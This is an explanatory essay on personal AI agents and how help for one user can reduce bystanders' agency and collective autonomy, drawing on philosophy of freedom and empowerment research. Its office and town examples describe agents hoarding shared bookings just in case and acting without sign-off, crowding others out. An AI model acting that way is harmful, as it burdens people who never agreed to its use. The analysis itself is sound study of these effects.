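# Personal AI agents and collective autonomy: when help for one person limits the agency of others

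## Personal agents, preferences and the people around them

A personal AI agent is software that carries out tasks for one person across several online services. It searches, books, buys, writes messages and negotiates, based on that person's instructions and what it has learned about their preferences. Most writing about these agents concerns the people they work for. A smaller part concerns whether helping one person can limit what others can do, and whether a society in which most people have agents would govern itself more or less than it does today.

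Suppose forty people in an office share two good meeting rooms. One of them, a manager, tells her agent that she never wants to be stuck without a place to meet. The office calendar opens each day's slots at midnight two weeks ahead, and the agent immediately reserves the larger room for every hour she might conceivably need it. It releases the hours she doesn't need, usually on the morning of that day. This works well for her. Her colleagues still meet, and on most days the large room comes free at some point. But anyone who has to invite a client a week ahead can't use a room that comes free an hour before the meeting. So they plan as if the room did not exist, or they stop proposing meetings that would need it.

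The manager asked for something ordinary, the calendar's rules allowed every booking, and nobody meant to crowd anyone out. A human assistant could have made the same bookings, but he would have had to stay up until midnight, and the other thirty-nine people would have complained to him by the end of the week. The agent can make an extra reservation with no effort, and the manager may not even know how many it makes.

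The manager is the agent's *user*, the person it acts for. Her colleagues are *bystanders*, people the agent affects although they don't use it and didn't agree to its use. A colleague with her own agent is still a bystander to the manager's.

### What an agent does and how it learns what the user wants

One current product of this kind is Meta's Muse. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent with its own browser and its own virtual machine, a computer that exists as software in a data centre. It can fill in forms, book travel, help to sell a car or bargain down a bill, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It asks for approval before it sends an email or buys something, though according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* it can finish "low-risk" tasks without the user's sign-off. A calendar reservation that anyone can cancel seems likely to count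 as low-risk if risk means risk to the user. Muse asks only the user for approval, not the other people a task may affect.

A recommender system, such as the one that fills a shop's home page, only ranks options. If one had suggested the large room to the manager, the room would have stayed free until she clicked, and she might have noticed that she was taking it for the fifth day running. A chatbot mostly answers when someone types. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as more proactive and longer-running than typical chatbots. That makes a large difference to bystanders, because an agent can change calendars and send messages even while the user is asleep.

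An agent can learn its user's preferences in several ways, each of which can fail differently. Instructions are the most direct, but they are nearly always incomplete. "Never stuck without a room" does not specify how sure the manager wants to be of having one, or how much trouble for other people would be too much. The agent can fill such gaps by asking the user questions, at the start or as cases come up, such as whether a smaller room would do. But good questions take up the user's time, which the agent was supposed to save.

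Memory means the user has to do less. Muse remembers what a user says in conversation and can act on details mentioned only once, and users can tell it to forget particular things. It also draws on connected accounts. The Business Times' *Meta’s new Muse AI app tops charts, draws strong reviews* names Facebook Marketplace, Instagram, Gmail, Apple and Google calendars and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable. In Meta's example of a dinner party, Muse suggests the menu and recalls the friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. This is convenient for the host, and quite possibly for the guests too, but the agent now holds facts about people who never set it up.

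An agent can also infer preferences from the user's past choices. These are plentiful and require no effort from the user, but they are the hardest source to interpret because they show only what a person chose from the options available at the time. If the agent always offers the large room and the manager always accepts it, the record will look like a strong preference for the large room, even though she may never have thought about it.

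### Getting what one prefers, agency and autonomy

Arguments about whether agents are good for people tend to conflate three things: getting what one prefers, agency, and personal autonomy. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers from 32 years of human-computer interaction research and found that authors often used "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably, for things as different as the feeling of having caused an event, material influence over a situation, and the experience that outcomes fit one's values. Few of the papers defined either word. The etymology recounted in the review suggests a workable distinction, since "agency" goes back to a Latin verb for doing and setting in motion, and "autonomy" to the Greek for self and law.

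*Agency* is a person's ability to act and to make a difference to what happens. It can fall even while the person's preferences are still met. If a colleague wants the large room on Tuesday and it comes free that morning, she gets what she wanted, but nothing she did made that more likely.

*Personal autonomy* is more demanding. It means governing one's own life by aims one has formed and endorses. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, describe it as self-rule, in which a person develops her own sense of what matters and makes the important decisions of her life accordingly. They distinguish the capacity for self-rule from its exercise, and hold that someone who has the capacity, and whom others respect as having it, still lacks part of autonomy if she never uses it. The opposite of autonomy is heteronomy, in which something other than oneself does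 the governing, as in manipulation or blind obedience. Following Kant, Laitinen and Sahlgren also count acting on whims and inclinations without caring whether one ought to as heteronomy. This is a difficulty for any system that learns from clicks, since people may click on a whim.

An agent can get a person more of what she prefers while reducing her autonomy. Suppose a freelance translator has an agent that accepts commissions for her. It has learned from two years of her choices that she accepts legal contracts at a good rate, so it finds more of them and fills her calendar eight months ahead. She would have accepted every one herself. Her income rises, and so, in one sense, does her agency, since she completes more work and more clients want her. But she had always meant to try translating novels once she had a free season, and she no longer gets one. A gap in her calendar would have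 prompted her to decide whether to make the change. Because the agent keeps the calendar full, the largest decision in her working life is made one contract at a time, without her ever considering it.

Delegation undermines the translator's autonomy here only because the agent pursued an aim she had not considered and made her own. If she had thought it over, decided that she wanted the money more than the novels, and told the agent to fill the year with contracts, her calendar would look the same and her autonomy would be intact.

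She also preferred to translate novels, so one could reasonably argue that her preferences weren't really satisfied. In that argument, "preference" means what she would want on reflection. Her acceptances are poor evidence of that, so the agent would need to ask her. "Preference" can also mean what she accepts, and claims about what agents do for people depend a good deal on which meaning the speaker intends.

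The case that personalisation makes users more autonomous predates the current products. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) discussed language models that learn from one user's feedback, at a time when no public chatbot did this at scale. Such models could adapt to a person's values, to narrower tastes such as length and formality, or to facts about the person. The paper lists autonomy among the benefits, meaning more choice and control over how the model behaves with personal data, and a sense of ownership and self-determination over the technology. Its stronger argument is that developers have already fitted unpersonalised models to the judgements of a small group of paid raters, so these models are not neutral. In one dataset it cites, roughly twenty workers supplied 80 per cent of the material. If a model will reflect somebody's preferences anyway, there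 is a decent case that they should be the user's.

The main doubt is that a person can control a tool without controlling her own life. Kirk and colleagues themselves list over-reliance, profiling and the reinforcement of existing biases as risks, and a system that learns from past choices will tend to perpetuate them, as the translator's agent did. A user can feel fully in charge of her agent without noticing which questions it no longer passes on to her.

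Their list is a taxonomy drawn from earlier literature. It doesn't measure anyone's autonomy, and it concerns what models write more than what agents do. However, Kirk and colleagues also consider effects beyond the user, and they count greater polarisation in society among the harms of reinforcing individual biases. They propose three tiers of limits. The first consists of national or supranational restrictions that neither companies nor users can switch off, followed by the technology company's own requirements and then the user's.

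Laitinen and Sahlgren draw a distinction that is useful for thinking about bystanders, between respecting a person's autonomy directly and promoting or hindering it indirectly. A system that misleads the person it is dealing with fails to respect autonomy directly. Indirect effects include the unintended results of widespread use, such as changes in "what alternatives for living one's life are available". The colleagues in the office are affected indirectly, because they have fewer options even though no one has manipulated them or interfered with their values.

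How much this matters depends on what the options were for. Laitinen and Sahlgren contrast hindering someone's religious freedom, which is grave, with making drivers stop at red lights, which interferes with what they are doing but hardly affects their autonomy. Losing a meeting room is more like stopping at a red light, in that it is a real loss of agency but a very slight loss of personal autonomy. If the same mechanism deprived people of a school place or an affordable flat, it would affect their lives much more. Whether the office as a group has also lost something, beyond what its members have lost, depends on what "collective autonomy" means, and the term has several senses.

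### How far people use such agents in late 2026

Meta introduced its agent Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated more than 902,000 downloads in the first six days, according to The Business Times. A few weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported, citing internal Meta data, that over 3 million people gave the agent at least one prompt a week and over 4 million used it in some way. The Straits Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* lists xAI's Grok Bot and the agent mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT as competitors, with a Google app reportedly on the way.

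One prompt a week is a low threshold, and a prompt need not lead to any action. The companies that receive agents' orders and bookings can count actions more directly, and several did so in November 2026. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*, reported that outside agents had booked four Uber rides in one week, and that their activity at the delivery company DoorDash and the lodging site Airbnb was also negligible. According to the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, that was the week of Halloween, one of Uber's busiest, and DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, put orders from outside agents at several hundred in total. DoorDash handles nearly a billion orders a quarter, so the agents' share was less than one in a million. Airbnb, which takes close to half a million bookings a day, called the agents' share entirely insignificant. At Shopify, which runs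 online shops for merchants, customers first tried handing purchases over to agents in the third quarter, and the company's head, Harley Finkelstein, called the volume small but growing.

Executives offered reasons why AI agents aren't taking off. Booking an Uber by hand takes about 50 seconds, according to the company's finance chief in TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off*, so an agent has little time to save. Airbnb's Brian Chesky said on an earnings call that around 80 per cent of travellers enjoy researching their trips. He has a commercial interest in the matter, since Airbnb plans to launch its own agent in the first half of 2027, according to Mint's *Airbnb to launch AI travel agent in 2027* (2026).

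Distrust probably explains as much as convenience does. Rzeczpospolita also reports survey results from the travel company Expedia, in which 53 per cent of travellers were happy to take AI suggestions for an itinerary, but two thirds would not let a bot buy or book, and only 8 per cent would feel comfortable with AI completing the transaction. Their distrust may be justified. When the payments company Visa set 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair-styling device in a simulation, they completed the task correctly 57 per cent of the time. The best agent managed 82 per cent and the worst under 29.

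The platforms' counts may be too low, because an agent that works through an ordinary browser can be hard to tell from a person, and some companies block outside agents altogether. But even if Uber's count were a hundred times too low, the true figure would be only four hundred rides in a week. More than 400 million customers used Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, over twelve months, but that assistant belongs to Amazon and works inside its shop, so it is not a personal agent. Its popularity suggests that people will accept AI help while they shop, which is a smaller step than letting their own agent do the shopping.

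Nobody has yet observed a city or market in which most people have a personal agent, so much of the evidence about bystanders comes from mathematical models, experiments and older technologies that did part of the same job. This weakens some claims more than others. A single agent could already tie up an office's meeting room, but claims about how a whole society governs itself depend on millions of agents that people trust with their errands, which did not exist as of November 2026.

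## What autonomy can mean for more than one person

A personal agent could damage collective autonomy in one sense of the term without affecting it in the others. The term can refer to the combined freedom of a group's members, or to whether they could all use that freedom at once. It can also refer to some people's exposure to the power of others, to the relationships in which people form their aims, or to a group's ability to govern itself. In the office with two meeting rooms, what the manager's colleagues have lost differs with each sense, and in at least one sense the office as a whole has lost nothing.

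### How much freedom there is and who has it

In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), the political philosopher Hillel Steiner treats freedom as a quantity. He defines a person as unfree to do something if and only if another person's act makes it impossible. He concludes that when one person gains freedom, other people lose the same amount, so there can never be "an absolute loss of (or gain in) individual liberty". He calls this the Law of Conservation of Liberty.

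The argument depends on describing actions very precisely. Many people can use a meeting room, but only one can control the large room from ten to eleven next Tuesday, because whoever does so stops everyone else. David Schmidtz (1996), in *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights*, quotes Steiner's example of Boris Becker and John McEnroe, who were both free to compete at Wimbledon in 1990 but couldn't both be free to win. On this argument, even inventions don't increase total freedom. When someone puts a can of beer in his new refrigerator, he becomes free to fetch it and his neighbours become unfree to fetch that can.

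The office's two rooms are each open eight hours a day, for a total of sixteen room-hours. If forty colleagues share them equally, each gets 24 minutes. If the manager's agent takes six hours of the large room, the other thirty-nine share ten hours, or about 15 minutes each, but the total is still sixteen. So on Steiner's view, the agent can't make the office less free, and no number of agents could make a society less free. Agents just move freedom from some people to others, so a bystander can only complain that the new distribution is unfair.

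Schmidtz finds this unconvincing. He points out that Becker and McEnroe were both free to *concede* the match. Neither did, and neither prevented the other from doing so, so two people had the same precisely described freedom at the same time. In an ordinary sense, a passenger is free to take a certain seat on a bus simply because nobody else is going to take it.

Ian Carter went to Manchester mostly to study with Steiner (Carter, 2021), but he came to a different view. In *A Measure of Freedom*, Carter (2004) asks when one person or one society is freer than another. The question about societies would hardly be worth asking if the total amount of freedom never changed. Carter wants a purely empirical measure because he thinks freedom has value as such, beyond the value of being free to do particular things. Matthew Kramer's *The Quality of Freedom* also sets out to measure each person's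 overall freedom and each society's aggregate freedom. Dowding and van Hees (2008), in *Counterfactual Success Again*, want to compare groups within a society as well.

In *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, Andreas Schmidt (a different philosopher from David Schmidtz) explains that Carter's measure counts sets of actions that a person can perform *together*, which matters for bystanders. A robber who says "your money or your life" leaves his victim free to keep either one, but not both. The manager's agent does something similar on a small scale. It leaves a colleague free to invite a client and free to use the large room, but not to plan the two together.

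The measure also depends on probability. Suppose that any of forty colleagues who tried to book the large room for next Tuesday at ten would succeed nine times in ten, because the room often stands empty. If a guaranteed freedom counts as 1, the forty have 36 between them. Once the manager's agent books the slot, the manager has 1, everyone else has 0, and the total has dropped from 36 to 1. If instead all forty want that hour every week and the calendar picks one of them at random, each has a chance of one in forty. Those chances add up to 1, and the total is still 1 after the agent's reservation. Carter's full measure covers everything a person can do, but this simplified version suggests where the two philosophers disagree. Steiner's law looks about right for things that everybody is already trying to get, but badly wrong for things with spare capacity, which an agent uses up when it books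 just in case.

So whether help for one person limits others depends on who is right. If Steiner is, it always does, by exactly the amount of the help, and the same would be true of help from a human assistant. If Carter is, we have to check each case. Bystanders may lose far more than the user gains, or they may lose nothing, as when an agent promptly releases rooms that its user would have forgotten to cancel.

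The abolition of slavery is a hard test for Steiner. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3*, an essay on whether freedom adds up, observes that if anything could make a country freer, surely freeing about 12 per cent of its population would. But slave-owners lost the freedom to command other people's labour, so by Steiner's count the total amount of freedom did not change. Steiner can answer that the case against slavery was always about who had the freedom. Schmidtz sees some merit in this answer, because it prevents anyone from justifying an invasion of some people's liberty by claiming that the total will rise.

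Distribution matters even to people who think the total amount of freedom can change. In *Freedom and its Distribution*, Schmidt (2013) rejects the claim that the total is constant but argues against simply maximising it, because additional freedom is worth less to someone who already has a lot, and because it is unfair to burden a few people heavily to raise the total. For example, the manager's sixth hour in the large room is worth less than a first hour would be to a colleague who has none.

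Under the economist Amartya Sen's idea of equality of autonomy, a society should spread the ability and means to choose one's course in life as equally as possible. People differ in how well they can turn the same resources into opportunities, so equality requires more than an even share of bookings, and giving everyone the same free agent would not benefit everyone equally. The agent might do little for a night-shift worker whose employer changes her hours at short notice, and a great deal for a man who reads slowly and has been putting off a training application for years. Other people's agents would cause a loss in Sen's sense if they widened the gap in people's means to choose how to live.

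### Cohen's locked room

The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a room with one heavy, locked door. Any of them can fetch the key and get out, but the door opens just far enough for one person and then closes for good. Cohen adds that nobody leaves.

Cohen imagined ten prisoners in a room that at most one of them can leave. Each would get out if she tried, so a count of individual freedoms to leave comes to ten. The count would be the same if the door let all ten out, one after another. Cohen called his prisoners *collectively unfree* because each is free only on condition that the other nine don't use their freedom. He was responding to the argument that workers under capitalism are free because any of them could work his way out of the working class. Cohen replied that perhaps any of them could, but they couldn't all do it.

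The example depends heavily on the assumption that nobody leaves. Suppose each prisoner has a 1 per cent chance of going for the key on a given day. The chance that at least one of the other nine does so is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9 per cent. It rises to 61 per cent if each has a 10 per cent chance, and to 99.8 per cent if each has a 50 per cent chance. People leave many of their options unused because using them takes effort, and this keeps the options open for everybody else, but an agent can use them with almost no effort.

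Other people's agents would cause collective unfreedom if they turned something everyone could do into something only some people can do. A nursery might let any parent change that day's pick-up time, since few ever ask. If every parent's agent adjusts the time daily to suit the traffic, the nursery will have to cap the changes at, say, three a day. Any one of sixty parents can still make a change, but no more than three can do so on the same day.

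People can be free to do something even if they couldn't all do it at once. John Gray answered Cohen with the example of a telephone system, which can't carry a call from every subscriber at the same moment, yet we don't think telephones make their owners unfree. A shared limit is therefore not a grievance in itself, and anyone who claims that the people in Cohen's room are collectively unfree has to explain why their limit is worse than the one on telephone calls.

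Kramer, as Schmidt reports him, explains the problem without appealing to collective freedom. He says each prisoner lacks the freedom to leave *without* trapping the other nine, which is worth much more than the freedom to leave and trap them. In 2013 Schmidt did not dispute this, but he suspected that readers' intuitions mislead them anyway, because it is hard to imagine ten people all staying beside a door they could unlock. In *Does collective unfreedom matter?* he argues that Kramer has explained only half of the problem. Suppose that nine of the prisoners are convicts and the tenth is innocent. If someone left, the convicts who remained would merely serve the sentences they deserve, but the innocent prisoner would stay locked up for life. She has to wait two hours before she may go, and during that time her whole future depends on what the other nine decide to do. Yet on Kramer's account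 there is little wrong with her position, because leaving wouldn't weigh on her conscience.

### Exposure to someone else's power

Republican theories of freedom (unrelated to the American party) concern this dependence. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one party dominates a person in a choice to the extent that it has the power to interfere in that choice and she does not control that power. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets her do as she likes. She has plenty of options, but she isn't free because she would lose them if he changed his mind.

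Domination comes in degrees, which depend largely on how a person can control the other's power. Schmidt illustrates the kinds of control with a friend who can drop in for a visit. The householder can close the door beforehand, ask her to leave if she overstays, or call the police if she enters while he is on holiday. Because he has all three options, her power to visit doesn't dominate him. The manager's colleagues have less control because they can't refuse her agent's reservation in advance or cut it short. They can only complain afterwards, which requires the calendar to show who made the booking. Office calendars usually show this, but restaurant and clinic booking pages usually don't.

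Schmidt uses this to explain what is wrong in Cohen's room. Each prisoner can take away nearly all of the others' freedom by walking out. Each can also protect herself by leaving first, but that would do to the other nine what she fears one of them will do to her. Schmidt compares her to a woman who can stop a man from humiliating her in public only by shooting him. The woman has a sort of control, but nobody would say she consents to the humiliation by not shooting him.

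On Pettit's account, telephone subscribers do not dominate one another, because no single subscriber can block another's call and they have no means of coordinating to do it together. Similarly, if a thousand people each set up an agent independently, the agents may crowd out a bystander without anyone dominating her. But if all the agents run on one provider's system and the provider can change how they bid or book, the provider has a power over bystanders that the users do not have separately. On his account, this makes bystanders less free even if the provider never uses that power.

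Many philosophers resist that last step. They argue that an unused power prevents nothing, and that if its holder is likely to use it, a person's freedom is already lower on a probabilistic measure like Carter's. Schmidt himself defended the liberal view against the republican one in 2013, and in the later article he treats the locked room as one argument for the republican view, but not a decisive one. For bystanders, the two views differ most when a provider has great power but strong commercial reasons not to abuse it.

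### Relationships in which people form their aims

A person could keep all her options, with nobody in a position to take them away, and still become less able to govern her life by her own aims. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's 2000 essay collection popularized the term *relational autonomy* for a family of views on which autonomy depends on a person's relations with others. Many of these views start from a feminist suspicion of the idea of the self-sufficient individual. An essay in The Philosopher cites Eva Feder Kittay's observation that dependency is inescapable in human life and that care keeps every society going.

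Relational accounts of autonomy include a modest causal claim and a more ambitious one. The modest claim is that people acquire and keep the ability to make up their own minds with the help of parents, teachers and friends, and can lose it in bad company. The ambitious claim is that being in certain relations with other people is part of what autonomy *is*, so a person in a servile position lacks it whatever she thinks or wants.

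Suppose a retired mechanic's neighbours used to bring him their bicycles and ask his advice about the gears, but their agents now book the cheapest repair shop within a mile. He can still mend bicycles, and no one has any new power over him. But people have stopped asking for his opinion, and if his confidence in his own judgement came partly from their asking, he has lost something that a list of his options would not show. None of the neighbours decided to stop consulting him; they used agents and got their bicycles back sooner.

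Bystanders may also stop wanting what they can't have. Colleagues who can never plan on using the large room may come to prefer the small one. If someone then asked whether the manager's agent bothered them, they would truthfully say no.

Users can narrow their own lives in a similar way. In *Social Autonomy ≠ Social Empowerment*, Wallace and McIntyre argue that people who can choose their company tend to choose similar and familiar people. They then become less comfortable with strangers, which strengthens the tendency. This reduces their ability to get on in the full range of settings open to them, which Wallace and McIntyre call social empowerment (unrelated to the machine-learning measure called empowerment). Their model draws on evidence from several disciplines but predates personal AI agents. If it holds, an agent that arranges dinners with people its user already likes would speed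 up this process and also affect the people who aren't invited.

Feminist critics, including Serene Khader, object to the ambitious version of relational autonomy, which treats good social relations as part of autonomy itself. Khader argues that, on this view, people who live under oppression lack autonomy. Since respect for autonomy is what normally stops others from overriding a person's choices for her own good, the theory would remove that protection from the people who most need it, and could push them towards arrangements that deepen their oppression. Her objection does not apply to the claim that social relations affect autonomy causally, and that claim is enough here. Other people's agents harm a bystander's personal autonomy if they alter her relationships so that she becomes less able to form aims, trust them or act on them. Somebody would have to show this for actual people over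 some years, rather than define the mechanic as heteronomous as soon as his neighbours stop calling.

### Groups that govern themselves

A group agent is a group that can form judgements and act on them as one, as courts, companies and town councils do. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that such a group's judgements can't always match the majority view of its members on each question. Suppose three councillors must decide whether to ban residents from reserving the town hall just in case they need it. They agree that they should ban this if the reservations keep other people out and the town could enforce a ban.

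| | Reservations keep people out | The town could enforce a ban | Ban them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor A | yes | yes | yes |
| Councillor B | yes | no | no |
| Councillor C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A majority of the council accepts each reason for a ban, but a majority also rejects the ban. To be consistent, the council needs a procedure, such as voting on the reasons and accepting whatever follows. Under that procedure, it will adopt a ban that two of its three members oppose. The council's judgement comes from its members' judgements, but nobody could work it out by asking each member about the ban.

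The autonomy of a group agent is its ability to reach judgements by its own procedure and to carry them out. On the second part, Schmidt holds that a group is free to do something if it would succeed if it tried. He uses Frank Hindriks's example of several people who can carry a piano upstairs, although none of them could do his part without the rest. Cohen's ten prisoners have no procedure for deciding anything, so Hindriks would not call them free or unfree as a group. Other people's agents reduce a council's autonomy if they corrupt the way it reaches decisions or make its decisions ineffective. For example, if the council allowed each household two evenings a month in the hall and agents booked a third in a cousin's name, the council's rule would not control how the hall was used.

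Political self-determination applies the same idea to a whole people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* notes that pursuing self-determination, whether for a person or a group, can call for state intervention of a kind that liberals don't normally allow. A people that wanted to decide how agents behave in its shops and clinics would probably have to restrict what individual users may tell their agents to do.

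The members of a group can also govern themselves by agreeing to limit their own conduct for a shared aim. The social philosophers André Gorz and Cornelius Castoriadis developed this idea of collective self-limitation. Gorz applied it to hours of work, and environmental writers have since applied it to consumption. Many small limits of this kind last without enforcement, although a sceptical tradition going back to Hegel holds that they cannot. In most offices, for example, people understand that nobody should monopolise the best meeting room. People seldom write such customs down, so an agent that follows the written rules of a calendar will break them without its user noticing. The group then has to make the custom a formal rule to keep it.

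Social psychologists use "collective autonomy" more narrowly, to mean a group's freedom to determine and practise its own identity. In *The Chains on All My People Are the Chains on Me*, Kachanoff, Taylor and colleagues (2019) ran four studies and concluded that when others restrict this freedom, they undermine members' personal autonomy and psychological well-being. A restriction on the group can therefore harm its members even if no one has interfered with them individually.

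The link is hard to extend to personal agents, however. In a review, Kachanoff, Gray and colleagues define the restriction as people's belief that other groups *want* to stop theirs from expressing its identity and determining its behaviour. No one in the office believes this of the manager. A minority whose language the agents handled badly might well come to believe it of the majority, or of the provider. Kachanoff and colleagues also hypothesise that groups seek power and status because they expect others to restrict a group that lacks them. If that is right, people who know that their community has the weaker agents could feel restricted before anyone had tried to restrict them.

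### One town in which everyone has an agent

Suppose a town of 6,000 adults has a hall that any resident may use for an evening. It is available twenty evenings a month, and residents used to need about twelve. They applied to the caretaker, who had favourites and turned a few people away. Now every resident has an equally good agent from the same provider. When a month's evenings become available, each agent applies for one in case its user needs it, and the provider's software draws twenty names at random. Most of the winners give their evening back on the day, and residents still use about twelve. The elected council has debated the arrangement, could end it with a vote, and has chosen to keep it.

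By Steiner's count, the town is as free as before, because one person still controls each of the twenty evenings. The distribution has arguably improved, since the people the caretaker disliked now have the same chance as his friends.

A count modeled on Carter's gives the opposite result for anyone who has to plan ahead. If each resident who applied to the caretaker would have had a 95% chance of success, the chances of 6,000 people added up to 5,700. Now each has a one in 300 chance, and the sum is 20. The answer to Cohen's question, how many could have an evening if they all wanted one, is 20 in both cases. The hall already had this limit before the agents caused people to reach it.

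Whether the arrangement achieves non-domination depends largely on the council. Residents gain by no longer having to please the caretaker. The provider could tamper with the draw, but if the council can detect tampering, residents have some control over the provider through the council. If it can't, they have escaped the petty tyranny of a caretaker they all knew but are now subject to a power they can't see.

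Personal agents could help or harm relationships. A newcomer who never dared approach the caretaker can now use her agent to book the hall for her daughter's party. The choir and the chess club, which used to phone each other to swap evenings, no longer have any reason to talk. Someone would have to find out whether those calls had benefited the people who made them.

The town has lost no autonomy as a group agent, because it decided by its own procedure and got the arrangement it chose. Its members don't believe that another group wants to suppress them, so a questionnaire based on Kachanoff's concept would show no loss either. If the provider had introduced the draw without asking, and the council had been unable to stop it, each resident would have the same chance of an evening, but the town would no longer govern its hall.

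### Whether only individuals can be autonomous

Many philosophers would object that the last sentence describes nothing real, or nothing that matters apart from its effects on residents. Schmidt gives several reasons for treating the freedom of a society as the sum of its members' freedom. Freedom is valuable because it is good for individuals, who use it to pursue their own idea of a good life and to change their minds. A group may be able to act without having a life to lead or any moral standing. Isaiah Berlin warned that talk of collective freedom makes it easy to restrict a person in the name of her "real" freedom. And because each person belongs to many groups, such as a social class, perhaps a church, hip hop fans and people who share her surname, anyone who counts the freedom of groups has to decide which groups to include.

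Schmidt accepts that people do things together. On Schmidt's account, a man's freedom to skate in a formation team counts as *his* freedom, even though it depends on the rest of the team. By the same reasoning, the town's power over its hall would count as each resident's freedom to take part in decisions about it.

List and Pettit's account answers the question about surnames, because a town council has a procedure for making decisions and people who share a surname don't. Berlin's warning still holds, but it concerns what a group may do to its members, and saying that a council governs itself doesn't imply that it may do as it likes. Adding up individual freedoms also has a problem with scale. One vote among 6,000 almost never changes a result, so the residents' separate effects on the rule add up to very little whether the town or the provider makes it. An individualist's best reply borrows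 from Pettit: when the provider makes the rule, each resident is subject to a power she has no share in controlling. Most of the town's complaint then becomes one that residents can make for themselves.

It doesn't cover the council of three, which adopted a ban that two members opposed but that followed from reasons most of them accepted. If residents' agents find a way around the ban, those two councillors get the outcome they personally preferred, but the council has still failed to carry out its decision.

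## Measuring how help for one person reduces another's control

Few of the losses described so far are quantified, but machine learning offers a way to measure one kind, a fall in how much a person's actions determine what happens next. Researchers call this degree of control *empowerment*. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a measure that would apply to any agent, whatever its goals. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses it to study what happens to a bystander when an assistant works for somebody else.

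### Empowerment in bits

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) defines the measure as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what it senses at a later time. In information theory, a channel is anything that carries a signal, such as a telephone line, and its capacity is the most information it can carry. Here the signal is a person's choice of action, and it is read from the later state of the world. Her actions carry a lot of information if an observer could work out exactly what she did from that later state alone, and none if things would have turned out the same whatever she did.

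In symbols, E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where s is the present state, A is the person's action and S′ is the later state. The mutual information I equals H(S′) − H(S′ | A), the uncertainty about the later state minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The maximum is taken over all the ways she could choose among her actions.

Suppose one of the manager's colleagues can make four requests: the large room or the small one, in the morning or the afternoon. If every request succeeds, her four actions lead to four different states. When the four are equally likely, the uncertainty about the booking is 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to identify one of four possibilities. Knowing her request removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. Then the manager's agent takes the large room for the whole day, and the calendar moves anyone who asks for it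 to the small room at the time they requested. The colleague's four actions now lead to only two states. She can still choose the time but not the room, so her empowerment falls to 1 bit.

If the calendar instead ignored all requests and assigned rooms and times at random, she would still get each of the four bookings sooner or later. But knowing her request would not reduce the 2 bits of uncertainty about which booking she would get, so her measured control would be 2 − 2 = 0 bits.

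A third calendar refuses requests for the large room, so she can get the small room in the morning, the small room in the afternoon, or nothing. If she makes the four requests equally often, her actions carry 1.5 bits. If she asks for the large room less often, so that the three outcomes are equally likely, they carry log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which is her empowerment. Because getting nothing is one more state she can bring about, she scores higher when the calendar refuses her than when it gives her the small room, even though most people would prefer the small room.

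Empowerment concerns only what a person could do, so a colleague who never books a room has as much of it as one who books daily. It is a rather narrow measure of agency, and it does not capture whether a person's aims are their own, as personal autonomy requires.

### Why assistants learned to raise it

An assistant that does not know what its user wants usually has to infer her goal from her behaviour, and a wrong model of how she behaves will lead it to infer the wrong goal. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) instead trained assistants to increase the user's empowerment. In one of their illustrations, a robot works out that a person would have more empowerment with two particular doors open, without needing to know which door she wants to use. They also tested the approach with real users. It did not outperform an assistant that knew the goal, but it offered a way to help when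 the goal was difficult to infer.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) later proved, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, that over a long enough horizon the assistant's empowerment objective gives a lower bound on a squared version of the human's own objective. An assistant that increases the first therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the second. The proof assumes that the person's rewards are uniformly distributed over all possibilities, so she might want anything.

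More recent work applies the objective to language models. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports an 18-person study in which participants, judging as users, preferred an assistant trained this way to a strong baseline 78 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues point out that earlier research on such objectives either paired one assistant with one person or treated the other people present as adversaries, without measuring how the assistance affected them.

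### What counts as disempowering a bystander

Yang and colleagues put a user, a bystander and an assistant in the same environment. The assistant works only for the user. A revised version of their paper, titled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, adds a theorem and more test environments.

Let J(π) be the bystander's expected empowerment over a whole run when the assistant follows policy π, with later moments counting for less. Let π₀ be any policy chosen for comparison. The bystander's loss is D = J(π₀) − J(π), and the assistant disempowers her if D is greater than zero.

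The result depends heavily on the choice of π₀, which in the experiments was an assistant that acts at random. Suppose that a box has trapped the bystander, and an assistant trained to help the user leaves her there. A random assistant would sometimes knock the box out of the way, so the trained one has disempowered her relative to it, but not relative to an assistant that does nothing. The random reference can also make a trained assistant look better than it should, since a random assistant will sometimes wall people in. For a personal agent, the natural comparison is probably with what the user would have done by hand. The manager would have booked the large room now and then, and her colleagues' complaint is about the hours beyond that.

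The theorem rests on what the paper calls a *local tradeoff action*. This is a single move that raises the user's expected empowerment by at least some set amount and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η measure how much more the trained assistant chooses such moves than the reference assistant would, added up over the run. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently. Then

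D ≥ ηδ − ε,

so the assistant disempowers the bystander whenever ηδ is greater than ε. If it makes the equivalent of three extra tradeoff moves, each costing her at least 0.4 bits, and she gets back at most 0.5 bits in other ways, she loses at least 0.7 bits. If she might get back 1.5 bits, the theorem gives no answer.

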